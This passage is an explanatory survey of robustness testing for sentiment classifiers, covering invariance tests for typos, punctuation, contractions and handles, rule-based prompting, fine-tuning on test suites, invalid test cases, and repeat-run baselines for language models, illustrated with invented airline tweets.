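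Comparing groups also provides a weaker guarantee than comparing pairs. If typos changed the labels of ten tweets from negative to positive and ten others from positive to negative, the two groups could look the same despite the 20 changed labels. A penalty on pairs is more direct for typos, punctuation, contractions and links, because a few lines of code can produce any number of pairs. It also avoids the question of cause and effect, because both texts in a pair come from the same writer with the same opinion.

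### Stating the requirement in the prompt

A language model that follows instructions may not need any further training. In Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, the prompt lists rules derived from a test suite. One of the researchers wrote a short rule for each of the 38 tests in CheckList's sentiment suite. These are the rules for the surface edits:

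| Test | Rule in the prompt |
|---|---|
| One typo, two typos | "typos should be irrelevant to sentence sentiment" |
| Links and handles | "URLs and usernames should be irrelevant to sentence sentiment" |
| Punctuation | "end punctuation should be irrelevant to sentence sentiment" |
| Contractions | "contractions should be irrelevant to sentence sentiment" |

The prompt contained the rules for all the tests at once, followed by the text to classify. The researchers tried it on seven models and four tasks: sentiment, duplicate questions, reading comprehension and hate speech. They summarised each result in a score that combines ordinary accuracy *a* with the average pass rate *s* on the suite:

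*G* = 2*as* / (*a* + *s*)

This average, known as the harmonic mean, stays low if either number is low, so a model can't make up for poor accuracy by passing tests. The scores without and with the rules were as follows:

| Model | Parameters | All tasks | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 Small | 80 million | 38.6 → 37.3 | 72.7 → 72.7 |
| Flan-T5 Base | 250 million | 55.9 → 54.1 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
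| Flan-T5 Large | 780 million | 60.0 → 59.4 | 80.2 → 84.0 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 3 billion | 63.6 → 63.8 | 90.8 → 89.9 |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 43.2 → 46.3 | 89.2 → 87.1 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 11 billion | 61.6 → 63.3 | 82.1 → 84.1 |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | not published | 48.9 → 50.1 | 93.1 → 89.4 |

Across all tasks, the three smallest models got worse and the four largest improved, although Flan-T5 XL's gain was small enough to be chance. Luz de Araujo and Roth concluded that models need about three billion parameters to benefit from rules. The sentiment results don't fit that conclusion, because Flan-T5 Large, with under a billion parameters, gained the most, while Zephyr and ChatGPT got worse. ChatGPT already had the highest score without any rules, so a long list of them could lower its score the most.

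The typo rule's contribution is hard to determine because the scores average over all 38 tests, and only five of those concern surface edits. Across the four tasks, the five tests that improved most and the five that worsened most included none on typos, links, punctuation or contractions. The largest gains were in areas such as neutral sentiment, and the largest losses were on negation, opposites and pronouns.

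Some errors came from applying the wrong rule. When Luz de Araujo and Roth asked ChatGPT to name the relevant rules before answering, it cited the rule about neutral words and labelled a review praising a comedy film as neutral. Asking for these explanations lowered its sentiment score further, to 78.0. The researchers checked 40 explanations by hand and judged only 21 correct.

The rules also lengthened the average prompt from 75 tokens to 723, which costs money if an airline classifies millions of tweets. A team worried only about surface edits could keep only the four rules in the table above. That might avoid some of the confusion, though the study did not test such a short list. All seven models date from 2023 or earlier, and far more capable models have appeared since, so the individual scores are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would perform with the same prompt.

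### Does passing carry over to other tests?

A model trained on a test suite may pass its tests without learning the behaviour they are meant to check. Luz de Araujo and Roth looked for this effect in their fine-tuning study. They took a BERT model trained on SST-2 and fine-tuned it on part of CheckList's sentiment suite, using labels for the minimum functionality tests and the cross-entropy penalty for the invariance tests. They then measured the pass rate in four situations. In the easiest, the model had trained on other cases of the same test. In the other three, its training had left out the test, the whole capability (every robustness test, for example), or the whole test type (every invariance test, for example).

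They published combined scores *G* for these situations. Solving the formula for the pass rate gives *s* = *aG* / (2*a* − *G*), and with it these approximate results:

| Training data | SST-2 accuracy | Same tests | New test | New capability | New test type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 only | 91.7% | – | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| SST-2, then the suite | 82.3% | 100.0% | 91.3% | 79.6% | 55.0% |
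| SST-2, then SST-2 and the suite | 90.8% | 97.2% | 89.3% | 72.0% | 59.5% |
| SST-2 and the suite together, more dropout | 91.7% | 100.0% | 89.8% | 78.3% | 62.1% |

Training on the suite alone produced an almost perfect pass rate on the tests the model was trained on. On ordinary film reviews, however, its correct answers fell from 400 out of 436 to 359, so it made more than twice as many mistakes as before. A team that looked only at its test suite would have missed this decline.

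The gains carried over in part to tests the model had not been trained on. It passed 91% of the cases in a new test, well above the original 60.5%, and about 80% when the whole capability was new. Some of this improvement probably comes from neutral texts, which appear throughout the suite but not in SST-2, so almost any training on the suite would teach the model something about them. For a new test type, the pass rate fell below its starting point.

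Mixing ordinary reviews into the second stage of training restored most of the lost accuracy. The version in the last row also tripled the rate of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. It matched the original accuracy and still did better on new tests. Another variant needed less computation because it adjusted only the model's final layer on the mixed data. It kept accuracy at 92.2%, but its pass rate on practised tests reached only about 69%, which suggests that the fix has to change how the model represents the text, not just how it turns that representation into a label.

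One of these models became the nearly constant classifier that invariance tests can't detect. In the second stage, Luz de Araujo and Roth had trained it only on invariance and directional tests, without labels. It called 95.2% of the film reviews negative, although only 47.3% were, so its accuracy can't have been above about 52%. On the suite's minimum functionality tests, it called only 0.3% of the texts negative, although 43.4% were. The directional tests could not prevent this because they require only that a probability does not rise, or that it does not fall, and a prediction that never changes meets either requirement. They also provided almost no training signal, because the original model was so confident (0.97 on average) that their penalty was close to zero from the start.

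Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests for now, even though their best versions did well on sentiment. They are cautious because the benefit for new capabilities was small on duplicate questions, and no version improved significantly on new capabilities in reading comprehension.

Rules in a prompt seem less prone to overfitting than fine-tuning. In the prompting study, Luz de Araujo and Roth removed either the rule for the test being run or all the rules for its capability, then reran the models. With the basic prompt, removing the whole capability lowered the combined sentiment score by at most 1.2 points in any of the seven models. The fine-tuned BERT model's combined score was 9.4 points lower when its training left out the capability. The comparison slightly favours prompting, because the rules had produced only small gains on sentiment and removing them could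 not undo much. The small drops also mean that when results on typos improve after the typo rule is added, the other rules may contribute as much as that one.

Another way to avoid overfitting is to keep changing the tests. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, in which a language model generates new test texts similar to ones the classifier has failed, and a human tester keeps the valid ones. The developers fine-tune the classifier on the failures and then search again, partly to find errors that the fine-tuning introduced. This makes it harder for a classifier to pass by memorising a fixed suite. AdaTest takes more human work than a typo rule, which produces thousands of variants automatically, and it only finds the kinds of failure that the language model and the tester come up with.

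A simple version of the held-out design takes little work for surface edits. An airline could train its classifier on swapped letters and added handles, and keep natural misspellings and missing full stops for testing only. If failures become less common on the edits used in training but not on the others, the classifier has learned only those particular edits. The airline should also check accuracy on ordinary labelled tweets before and after the repair, because the damage to BERT appeared in that kind of check.

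## 2020 to 2026: when the edit itself changes the sentiment

Training a classifier to ignore an edit makes sense only if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged. If it doesn't, the invariance test starts from a wrong expectation, and its results can mislead in two ways:

| | Model keeps its label | Model changes its label |
|---|---|---|
| Edit preserves the correct label | pass | real failure |
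| Edit changes the correct label | missed error | false alarm |

The tester sees whether the model's label changed, but not whether the edit changed the sentiment. In a false alarm, the edit changed the sentiment and the model may have been right to change its label. In a missed error, the edit changed the sentiment but the model kept its label, so the case passes even though at least one of the two labels is wrong.

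Each kind of surface edit can change the correct label, though some do so more easily than others. These invented tweets include a harmless, a doubtful and a harmful version of each:

| Edit | Label should stay | Doubtful | Label can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | Great crew on the Denver flight. → Great crew on the Denver flight | Fine → Fine. | No, more delays. → No more delays. |
| Contraction | It's a short flight. → It is a short flight. | Don't fly with them. → Do not fly with them. | Let's go home. → Let us go home. |
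| Typo | Great crew. → Graet crew. | Bad food. → Abd food. | I used this airline last year. → I sued this airline last year. |
| Handle | Thanks for the quick rebooking. → Thanks for the quick rebooking. @k3VtQz | Great crew today. → Great crew today. @JetBlue | Never again, @JetBlue. → Never again, @united. |

### A full stop in a short message

Dropping the final full stop can change how sincere a text message seems. Gunraj, Drumm-Hewitt and colleagues (2016), in *Texting insincerely*, had people read short exchanges presented as text messages or handwritten notes. Readers found a reply less sincere if it ended with a full stop, but only in the text messages. According to *Text messages that end in a period seen as less sincere* (2015), a news report on the experiment, the same team then found that an exclamation mark made a reply seem more sincere.

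The replies in that experiment were single words such as "yup" (Poirier, Cook and Klin, 2025, *Read. This. Slowly*). A one-word message doesn't need a full stop to mark its end, so readers look for another reason the writer added one.

In *Is the period really "pissed"?*, Kemp, Kovacic and Beyersmann (2025) showed 200 Australian students 30 invented exchanges and asked how the friend who wrote the last message felt about it. The students rated messages of one word and of three to four words more negatively when they ended with a full stop. The full stop had no significant effect in messages of six to eight words.

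By that measure, it is safe to drop the full stop from the six-word "Great crew on the Denver flight." "Thanks for the quick rebooking." has five words, a length that Kemp and colleagues did not test. Most SST-2 sentences are much longer, so dropping their full stops should be harmless. Testers working with very short replies have more reason to worry that the edit changes the sentiment.

None of these researchers asked readers to sort messages into positive, negative and neutral, and a small change in a rating may not change the label. Poirier and colleagues tested a much stronger form of the effect by putting a full stop after every word, as in "No. Just. Go". The average rating for frustration or disgust rose from 5.13 to 5.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference was statistically clear, but the messages were already negative without the extra full stops. Removing all punctuation would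 weaken such a message without making it positive.

The experiments also used casual exchanges between friends. A complaint to an airline is more formal than a text to a friend, and possibly less formal than a film review. Celia Klin, one of the researchers, says in Binghamton University's account of a later experiment by the same group that the texters' relationship and the topic still need study, because they affect how formal an exchange is.

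### When a full stop is useful evidence

Full stops are not always unfriendly. In *What's the Point?* (Albritton, 2022), 41 American students wrote text messages in response to imagined situations. They added a final full stop to 3 of 37 messages congratulating a friend on a new job and to 11 of 34 messages consoling a friend who had not got one. Consoling someone seems to call for a calmer ending than congratulating them.

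A model could learn from such messages that a final full stop goes with bad news. Suppose good and bad news are equally common and the model has only the ending to go by. From the students' figures, it would calculate

P(bad news | full stop) = 0.324 / (0.324 + 0.081) ≈ 0.80

P(bad news | no full stop) = 0.676 / (0.676 + 0.919) ≈ 0.42

Deleting the full stop would then flip the prediction from bad news to good. This is a failure, because the deletion did not change the news. But the full stop is a useful cue in messages with unaltered punctuation, so teaching the model to ignore it could make the model somewhat less accurate on them. The exact probabilities are unreliable because the calculation uses only 71 messages.

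Albritton studied what people write, while Kemp and colleagues studied how people read. An invariance test depends only on whether a punctuation mark affects the meaning of a message, and a mark can be more common in sad messages without making any of them sadder.

### Exclamation marks, question marks and commas

Other marks are riskier to remove. The human ratings behind VADER had already shown that exclamation marks strengthen a sentiment, and Teh, Rayson and colleagues argued in *Sentiment Analysis Tools Should Take Account of the Number of Exclamation Marks!!!* that sentiment software should count them. In another study, Lee Teh, Rayson and colleagues collected 1,041 online comments and identified seven common ways to vary a text's surface. They had 500 people rate the sentiment of the variations and compared ten existing tools. They concluded that the tools needed to take such variations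 into account to match human readings of short comments.

A change in the strength of the sentiment is often harmless in a test that compares only labels. "Great crew!" is still positive without its exclamation mark. A test that also limits changes in probability should not require the same score for both versions, because a model that scores the second slightly lower may closely match human readers' judgments.

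Adding a question mark to "Great service" can turn praise into doubt. Removing the ellipsis from "Great..." can make a weary remark cheerful.

Deleting a comma can also change the sentiment. "No, more delays." means that the trouble continues, while "No more delays." may express relief. Both WildNLP's default setting and AllenNLP's simple rule would delete that comma. A tester can avoid most of these problems by removing only a final full stop, and only from texts of six or more words.

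### Contractions that do more than shorten

Expanding "It's" to "It is" in a remark about a short flight barely changes the tone. "Do not fly with them" sounds more forceful than "Don't fly with them", but both are clearly negative. An experiment like the one by Kemp and colleagues could measure how much force the longer form adds.

Expanding "let's" is riskier because it can change a sentence's likely meaning even when the expansion is correct. "Let's go home" is a suggestion, but "Let us go home" could be a plea from passengers stuck on a parked plane.

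The ending "'d" can stand for "had" or "would". In "I'd booked a window seat", only "had" fits, and expanding it to "would" leaves an obvious grammatical error. In "They'd put my bag on the right plane", a grammar checker would accept either word, because "put" has the same form after both. With "had", the sentence means that the airline did its job on one occasion, while "would" makes it describe a habit or something the staff were willing to do.

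These problems can't have had much effect on the contraction results so far. In *ER-TEST*, BigBird failed just 1.0% of the contraction cases, so at most 1.0% were false alarms. The failure rate doesn't limit the number of missed errors, because those cases pass.

### Typos that make another word

Swapping letters usually produces a non-word, which readers recognise as a mistake. The problem is more serious when the swap produces another word. For example, swapping the first two letters of "used" gives "sued", which turns a neutral remark about an airline into a report of a lawsuit, with nothing to suggest a typo.

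Swapping two adjacent letters inside a word can also change the sentiment. "At least the crew tried" gives the crew some credit, which is lost when "tried" becomes "tired". A swap can also turn "United" into "untied", though most readers would probably still guess the airline in a tweet that begins with "@united".

Replacing a letter can remove a negation, as when "The app is not working" becomes "The app is now working". A rule that picks any replacement letter at random could make this change, but a rule that uses only neighbouring keys would not, because "t" and "w" are not next to each other on a standard keyboard.

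Damage to a sentiment word is harder to judge. "Awflu delays" is still easy to read, so a classifier that calls it neutral has failed. "Abd food" is less clear, because someone who sees only the edited text may not realise that "abd" was "bad". The writer's intended sentiment is still negative, but a reader might reasonably answer "neutral". A tester has to decide whether the label represents the writer's intent or the reader's judgement. For an airline that sorts incoming tweets, a careful reader's judgement is the fairer standard, since the classifier doesn't see the original either.

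### Handles and links with a meaning

Unlike a random handle, a real one can identify who the writer is praising or blaming. Whether swapping it changes the correct label depends on the task. "Never again, @JetBlue" and "Never again, @united" express the same negative mood, so a classifier of the writer's mood should give them the same label. But if United wants to know how customers feel about United, only the second is a relevant complaint, and the label should change.

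Adding a real handle can also identify the target of the sentiment when the original text does not. "Great crew today." could be about any airline, but adding "@JetBlue" makes it about JetBlue. The sentence is still positive, but another airline should no longer count it as praise for its own crew.

A tweet's sentiment may depend on what it links to. "This is how my suitcase came back:" followed by a link could introduce a photograph of a broken suitcase or of one with a kind note attached. Replacing the link removes that evidence, which a classifier that reads only text never had. The correct label may then be unknown for both the original and the edited tweet, which makes the tweet a poor test case.

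Links may also be more common in neutral tweets, because news accounts tend to link to stories. If so, a classifier could gain accuracy by treating a link as weak evidence that a tweet is neutral, just as it treated the final full stop as evidence of bad news. Adding a random link to a happy customer's tweet would reveal this reliance on links. It would be a real failure, but the airline would have to weigh it against any accuracy gained on ordinary tweets.

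### Why false alarms gather among the failures

Even a rule that rarely changes the meaning can produce a long list of false alarms. Let *u* be the share of edits that change the correct label, *r* the share of those edits on which the model's label changes too, and *q* the flip rate on harmless edits. Then

share of failures that are false alarms = *ur* / (*ur* + (1 − *u*)*q*)

For a model that follows every change of meaning, *r* is 1, which gives these shares:

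| Edits that change the correct label | Flip rate of 10% on harmless edits | Flip rate of 5% | Flip rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 51% | 84% |

As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of test failures because improvement removes the real failures but not the false alarms. The same test whose failures mostly deserved attention in 2020 could produce mainly false alarms with a stronger model.

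In *AEON*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how many failed tests had the wrong label. They generated 8,000 test cases with four techniques on five data sets, two of which contained film and restaurant reviews. Models based on BERT failed 3,262 of them, or 41%. They drew 500 of these failures at random, 100 from each data set, and had three people label each edited text. In 44% of the sample, the majority chose a different label from the one the test had carried over from the original. If the sample was representative, about 23% of all test cases exposed a real error.

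The 44% doesn't apply to typos or punctuation, because all four techniques worked with whole words. Three of them chose replacements using a search or a measure of each word's importance. One search changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork", which reverses the verdict on the film. A program that looks for changed predictions will readily find such replacements, since changing the meaning reliably changes a good classifier's prediction. In the fourth technique, CheckList's contraction and name changes, the edits were made at random, but Huang and colleagues give no separate figure for it.

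Character edits have done much better in human checks, although the questions differed:

| Edits | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen typo that fooled BERT (Pruthi and colleagues) | whether the review kept its original sentiment | 48 of 50 did |
| One to three edits that the researchers expected to be harmless (Moradi and Samwald) | whether the text was understandable and unchanged in meaning | 94% were |
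| Word changes that caused failures (Huang and colleagues) | the correct label of the edited text | 56% kept it |

The first and last rows are the most comparable because both cover only cases that the model got wrong. Two of 50 reviews changed (4%, 95% Wilson interval 1% to 13%), far below 44%, even though Pruthi and colleagues' program also searched for harmful edits. But their rules protected short words and the first and last letters of each word, so the result is less reassuring about CheckList's unrestricted swaps.

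Tests that expect a change can also be invalid, as Khurana and colleagues found when they negated sentences automatically. Negating a negative sentence can make it neutral instead of positive, and a misplaced "not" may leave the sentiment unchanged. In some cases the researchers could not tell what the label should be.

### Filtering out bad test cases by program

Reading every test case takes time, so Huang and colleagues built a program, also called AEON, to remove doubtful ones. It finds the words that differ between the original and the variant and takes a short stretch of text around each. It then uses BERT to represent these stretches, and the whole texts, as lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are. The score for meaning combines three similarities:

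score = 0.1 × least similar stretch + 0.2 × average stretch + 0.7 × whole text

The program compares short stretches because two long sentences that differ in one word look almost identical overall. When "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" became "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece", the similarity score was 0.58, below the 0.87 limit for sentiment, so the program would remove the case. A second score measures how natural the variant is, based on how well BERT can predict each word from the others.

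Filtering lowered the share of failures that were false alarms from 44% to 26%. The paper does not make clear whether the researchers chose the limits using the same 500 cases. If they did, the filter would probably do somewhat worse on new cases.

False alarms also harm training, where they become wrongly labelled examples. Huang and colleagues retrained BERT on film reviews plus test cases that it had got wrong. Adding a small number of cases helped, but adding larger numbers chosen at random soon lowered accuracy and robustness. Cases that AEON ranked highly gave better results than random ones at every amount they tried.

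The filter would need changes before it could help with typos. A misspelling like "Graet" is improbable, so the naturalness score would reject many good typo cases. The meaning score may also be unreliable, because it depends on BERT, and typos disturb BERT's internal representation of a word. Such a filter could reject exactly the typos that a BERT classifier can't handle.

### Random swaps and real misspellings

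A typo test can preserve a sentence's meaning and still use mistakes that few people make. Belinkov and Bisk's German examples contained many phonetic spellings and missing letters but relatively few swapped letters. Deliberate misspellings differ from these unintentional errors.

Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, collected such deliberate spellings from social media to test software that detects toxic comments. They sorted them into five types:

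| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeated letters | stuppppid |
| Missing letters | stupd |
| Special characters | 5tupid |
| Mixed capitals | sTuPId |
| Capitals that spell out a second word | repubLIEcans |

Neighbouring-letter swaps, the only typos in CheckList's robustness tests, are not among the five. Repeated letters often add emphasis, so a classifier should perhaps respond a little more strongly to "sooo late" than to "so late". The spelling "RepubLIEcans" adds an accusation. In an otherwise neutral sentence, it could be the only sign of the writer's hostility, so an invariance test that introduced it would be wrong to expect the same prediction.

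Ye and colleagues put one such spelling into each comment and asked crowd workers whether the result was of good quality. The workers approved 1,339 of 1,707 comments, or 78%. Their approval rate was highest for capitals with a second meaning, at 89%, and they rejected more than 30% of the comments with missing letters or special characters. Because the type they approved most often is also the one that changes the meaning most, their approval doesn't establish that a spelling preserves the meaning.

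The spellings were real, but the sentences around them were less realistic because the researchers had first removed links, special characters and comments with non-standard words. A program then chose the word to replace by measuring its effect on a toxicity classifier. This method suits the study of deliberate evasion better than the study of accidental typos, which aren't aimed at the most important word.

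The four spelling correctors that Ye and colleagues tried restored 87% to 95% of words with mixed capitals, but only 29% to 70% of words with repeated letters. A corrector that fixes swapped letters may therefore leave common social-media spellings uncorrected.

A fixed set of typos can also become too easy as detectors change. In an earlier attack on Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, the spelling "idiiot" lowered a comment's toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20. When Ye and colleagues retested the misspelled comment in 2022, the detector had changed and scored it 0.88.

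An airline can test its classifier on realistic errors by correcting typos instead of adding them. It collects tweets that customers misspelt, has someone correct them, and checks whether the classifier gives both versions the same label. The type and position of each error then come from the customers. The person correcting the tweets still has to guess what each writer intended and leave deliberate spellings such as "sooo" alone.

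### Too much invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found that image classifiers trained to ignore small changes could also ignore changes that mattered. Text has the same problem in principle, and a short argument makes it plain. Suppose a classifier kept its label after every possible swap of two neighbouring characters, in every possible string of characters. A series of such swaps can put the characters of a text in any order. These two sentences contain exactly the same characters:

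- The food was good, not bad.
- The food was bad, not good.

It takes 39 swaps to turn the first sentence, which is positive, into the second, which is negative. If no swap ever changed the label, the classifier would have to give both sentences the same one. If insertions and deletions never changed the label either, it would have to give every text the same label, because such edits can turn any text into any other.

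Real tests don't require this much invariance. They make only one or two swaps in a natural text, and it doesn't matter in practice how a classifier labels the nonsense halfway between the two sentences. But even one swap can change the meaning, as when "used" becomes "sued". A repair that makes the classifier ignore every such swap will therefore sometimes make it give the wrong label.

Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser shows how a defence can create this blindness. It ignores the order of a word's inner letters, so it can distinguish "tried" from "tired", or "scared" from "sacred", only by the surrounding words. In "At least the crew tried", those words provide little evidence of which was meant.

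A tester can look for too much invariance by pairing harmless edits with meaningful ones of the same size:

| Original | Harmless swap | Meaningful swap |
|---|---|---|
| I used this airline last year. | I uesd this airline last year. | I sued this airline last year. |
| At least the crew tried. | At least the crew treid. | At least the crew tired. |

The flip rate should be low for the harmless swaps and high for the meaningful ones, provided that readers agree that the meaningful swaps change the label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a flip rate of zero in both columns, so its failure is visible only in the second. Meaningful pairs are harder to find because a program can list swaps that produce real words, but a person has to judge whether the sentiment of each sentence changes.

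### What testers can do about invalid cases

The easiest remedy is to restrict the rule. A typo rule can reject any swap that produces a dictionary word, and a contraction rule can leave out "let's" and "'d". This removes many false alarms before the test begins. But people do make typos that are themselves words, and spelling correctors often miss them. The restricted test therefore no longer covers one of the more troublesome kinds of error.

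CheckList's tolerance of 0.1 may prevent an unfair failure when a model lowers its score slightly because a sentence loses an exclamation mark. But the test still fails a model that becomes much more negative when "used" turns into "sued", even though a large change in meaning should produce a large change in probability. The tolerance also hides some real label flips close to the cut-off.

Testers sometimes argue that invalid cases don't matter when they compare models, since all the models receive the same ones. That works only if the models respond to them in the same way. Imagine 500 test cases, ten of which contain a real change of sentiment:

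| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flips on the 10 cases with a changed label | 10 | 2 |
| Flips on the 490 valid cases | 15 | 20 |
| Reported failure rate | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Failure rate on the valid cases | 3.1% | 4.1% |

Model A does better on the valid cases and recognises every real change of sentiment, yet model B has the lower reported failure rate. When two models differ by only about a point, a few invalid cases can reverse their ranking.

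Reading the failures would reveal the mistake, and there are only 25 for model A and 22 for model B. The readers should see each variant without its original, because someone who has seen the original would take "sued" in "I sued this airline last year." for a typo and miss that the sentence now describes a lawsuit. They should also read some of the passes, because that is where the missed errors are. If the edit had changed the correct label in 1% of the passes, a random sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one such case. Even careful readers will disagree about some texts, such as "Fine." on its own, and these are better left out of the count.

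## 2022 to 2026: large language models as sentiment classifiers

A large language model can classify sentiment without further training if given a prompt such as "Label this tweet as positive, negative or neutral." Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) compared 30 models in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) and used IMDB reviews to test sentiment classification. For a worst-case measure of robustness, they made small edits to the texts, including typos and contractions, and counted a review as correct only if the model labelled every tested version correctly.

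A worst-case score requires correct labels, and it combines two kinds of error. A model that scores 90% may have mislabelled 10% of the original reviews and never changed a label after an edit. Or it may have mislabelled 5% of the originals and another 5% only after they were edited. An invariance test would distinguish the two, because the first model would have a failure rate of zero and the second a rate of at least 5%. The models of 2022 are long out of date, so HELM's design is now more useful than its rankings.

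### A label made of text

Unlike a fine-tuned classifier, which always returns one of its labels, a prompted model writes text that the tester has to turn into a label. "Positive", "positive." and "The sentiment is positive" should all count as the same answer.

In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on identifying what people want from voice assistants and other services. They ignored capitalization, articles and punctuation when comparing the models' answers with the permitted labels. One model scored 0% on the voice-assistant commands because it wrote out its reasoning first and reached the 20-token limit before giving a label.

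A program that compares the labels in each pair of outputs might pass this model on every invariance test, because it would find no label before or after the edit. Testers should therefore count missing labels separately. They also have to decide how to score a model that answers "positive" for the original and gives no label for the variant. For an airline that sorts tweets automatically, that should count as a failure.

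The instruction has to stay the same in both runs, so the invariance test becomes

*f*(instruction, *T*(*x*)) = *f*(instruction, *x*)

Cho and colleagues follow this rule, as do Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. If a typo garbled the list of permitted labels, a changed answer would be weak evidence of how the model handles misspelt tweets.

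Characters added around a prompt can also affect accuracy. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of multiple-choice prompts. The most harmful addition lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, by an average of 21.6 points, while the most harmful edit to the prompt's words lowered it by 9.4 points. The additions lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable commercial model, by 1.9 points. A tester whose code accidentally adds a line break to the typo variants could blame the typos for failures that the line break caused.

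Probabilities are another difficulty. A commercial service may return only the text of the answer, which leaves the tester unable to apply CheckList's tolerance of 0.1. With an open model, the tester can calculate probabilities for the permitted labels. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, a study of French text, did this by taking the average log-probability *s*ₖ of the tokens in each permitted answer *k* and converting the averages into probabilities:

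P(*k*) = e^*s*ₖ / Σⱼ e^*s*ⱼ

If "positive" has an average of −0.2, "neutral" −1.2 and "negative" −2.2, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Averaging over tokens keeps a label from scoring badly just because it has more of them. The method also avoids missing labels and random variation, because the model doesn't write an answer.

### The repeat-run baseline

When a language model writes its answer, it usually chooses each token at random according to the tokens' probabilities. Testers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but Cho and colleagues note that even at zero some models may choose randomly between equally likely tokens. An unedited tweet can therefore get "neutral" in one run and "negative" in the next.

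Testers can send each original text twice to measure how often the label changes without any edit. If 2% of labels change when the same text is repeated and 5% change when a typo is added, only about 3 percentage points can be attributed to the typo.

Detecting a difference of that size takes a reasonably large test. With 500 tweets, the two rates give 10 and 25 flips. If no tweet flipped in both comparisons, McNemar's test gives (25 − 10)² / 35, or 6.4, which is above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. With 200 tweets, the counts are 4 and 10 and the result is 2.6, so chance could explain the difference.

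The baseline must also match the test's design. If a test case fails when any of ten variants changes the label, the tester needs ten repeats of the original. If label flips are independent, a model that flips 2% of labels at random would fail about 18% of such cases (1 − 0.98¹⁰) even without typos.

Subtracting the baseline gives only an approximate answer. Suppose a model with two labels calls a tweet positive with probability *p* and its variant positive with probability *p*′. If the runs are independent, then

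repeat flip rate = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

variant flip rate = *p*(1 − *p*′) + *p*′(1 − *p*)

difference = (*p* − *p*′)(2*p* − 1)

The same typo effect can produce very different results:

| *p*, original | *p*′, variant | Repeat flip rate | Variant flip rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 2.0% | 21.6% | 19.6 points |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 18% | 34% | 16 points |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
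| 0.90 | 1.00 | 18% | 10% | −8 points |

In the first three rows, the typo lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.20, but the difference falls to zero as the original answers become more erratic. In the last row, the typo makes the answer more predictable, which reduces the number of flips. Subtraction works well for a model that nearly always repeats its answers. For an erratic model, it is better to run both versions of each tweet perhaps ten times and compare how often each label appears, although this takes many more model calls.

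### LLMorph on three language models

In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe the software behind their large study of metamorphic relations. The user supplies texts, a task prompt and one or more relations, and LLMorph runs the tests and reports the failures.

Cho and colleagues selected 36 of their 191 relations and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. They drew 1,000 items for each of four tasks, using SST-2 for sentiment. The other tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and identifying how two things mentioned in a text are related. The average failure rate was 18%, with rates of 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 and 21% for Hermes 2.

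One of the 36 relations makes no edit. It sends the same input twice and expects equivalent answers, which makes it a repeat-run baseline for the others. It failed 10% of the time. These are the rates for that relation and several surface edits, with all four tasks and all three models combined:

| Edit | Failure rate | Points above the repeat rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – |
| Capitalisation changed | 10% | 0 |
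| Spaces added | 12% | 2 |
| Characters shuffled | 15% | 5 |
| Characters swapped | 18% | 8 |
| Characters deleted | 19% | 9 |
| Words misspelt | 20% | 10 |
| Keyboard mistakes | 21% | 11 |

By simple subtraction, almost half the failures in the keyboard test would have happened without any typos, and changing capitals did no harm. Shuffling characters caused fewer failures than swapping them, perhaps because the two rules edited different amounts of text.

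The baseline is probably somewhat too high for the typo rows, because the repeat tests had a different mix of tasks. When an input had two parts, such as a passage and a question, LLMorph could put typos in either part or in both, so one item produced three typo tests but only one repeat. As a result, relation naming, which had the highest failure rate overall (32%), supplied about 19% of the repeat tests but only 9% of the keyboard tests. Sentiment's shares were about 27% and 12%. The typos may therefore have had a slightly larger effect than the last column suggests.

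### What counts as a failure for sentiment

On sentiment alone, the three models failed 25% of the tests. This figure isn't comparable with BERT's 5.2% in CheckList's typo test because the two measure different things. Of the 25 relations that Cho and colleagues applied to SST-2, 19 required the same result before and after the edit. The other six required a different or stronger sentiment, for instance after a negation was added.

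LLMorph also asks for a sentiment score instead of a label, and it treats two scores as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1. A failure therefore doesn't have to be a flip. On a scale from 0 to 1, with a cut-off at 0.5 for the label, the two pass rules compare like this:

| Score before | Score after | CheckList | LLMorph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | pass, because the label stays the same | fail |
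| 0.52 | 0.45 | pass, because the change is small | pass |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | fail | fail |

Every change that fails under CheckList's rule would also fail under LLMorph's, but some changes would fail only under LLMorph's. LLMorph's rule therefore overstates the problem for a company that only sorts messages into groups.

Three of the relations apply only to sentiment, and they turn old ideas about emphasis into tests:

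| Edit | Expected result | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop changed to an exclamation mark | stronger sentiment | 13% |
| Emphasising adverbs added | stronger sentiment | 14% |
| Nouns and adjectives put in capitals | stronger sentiment | 21% |

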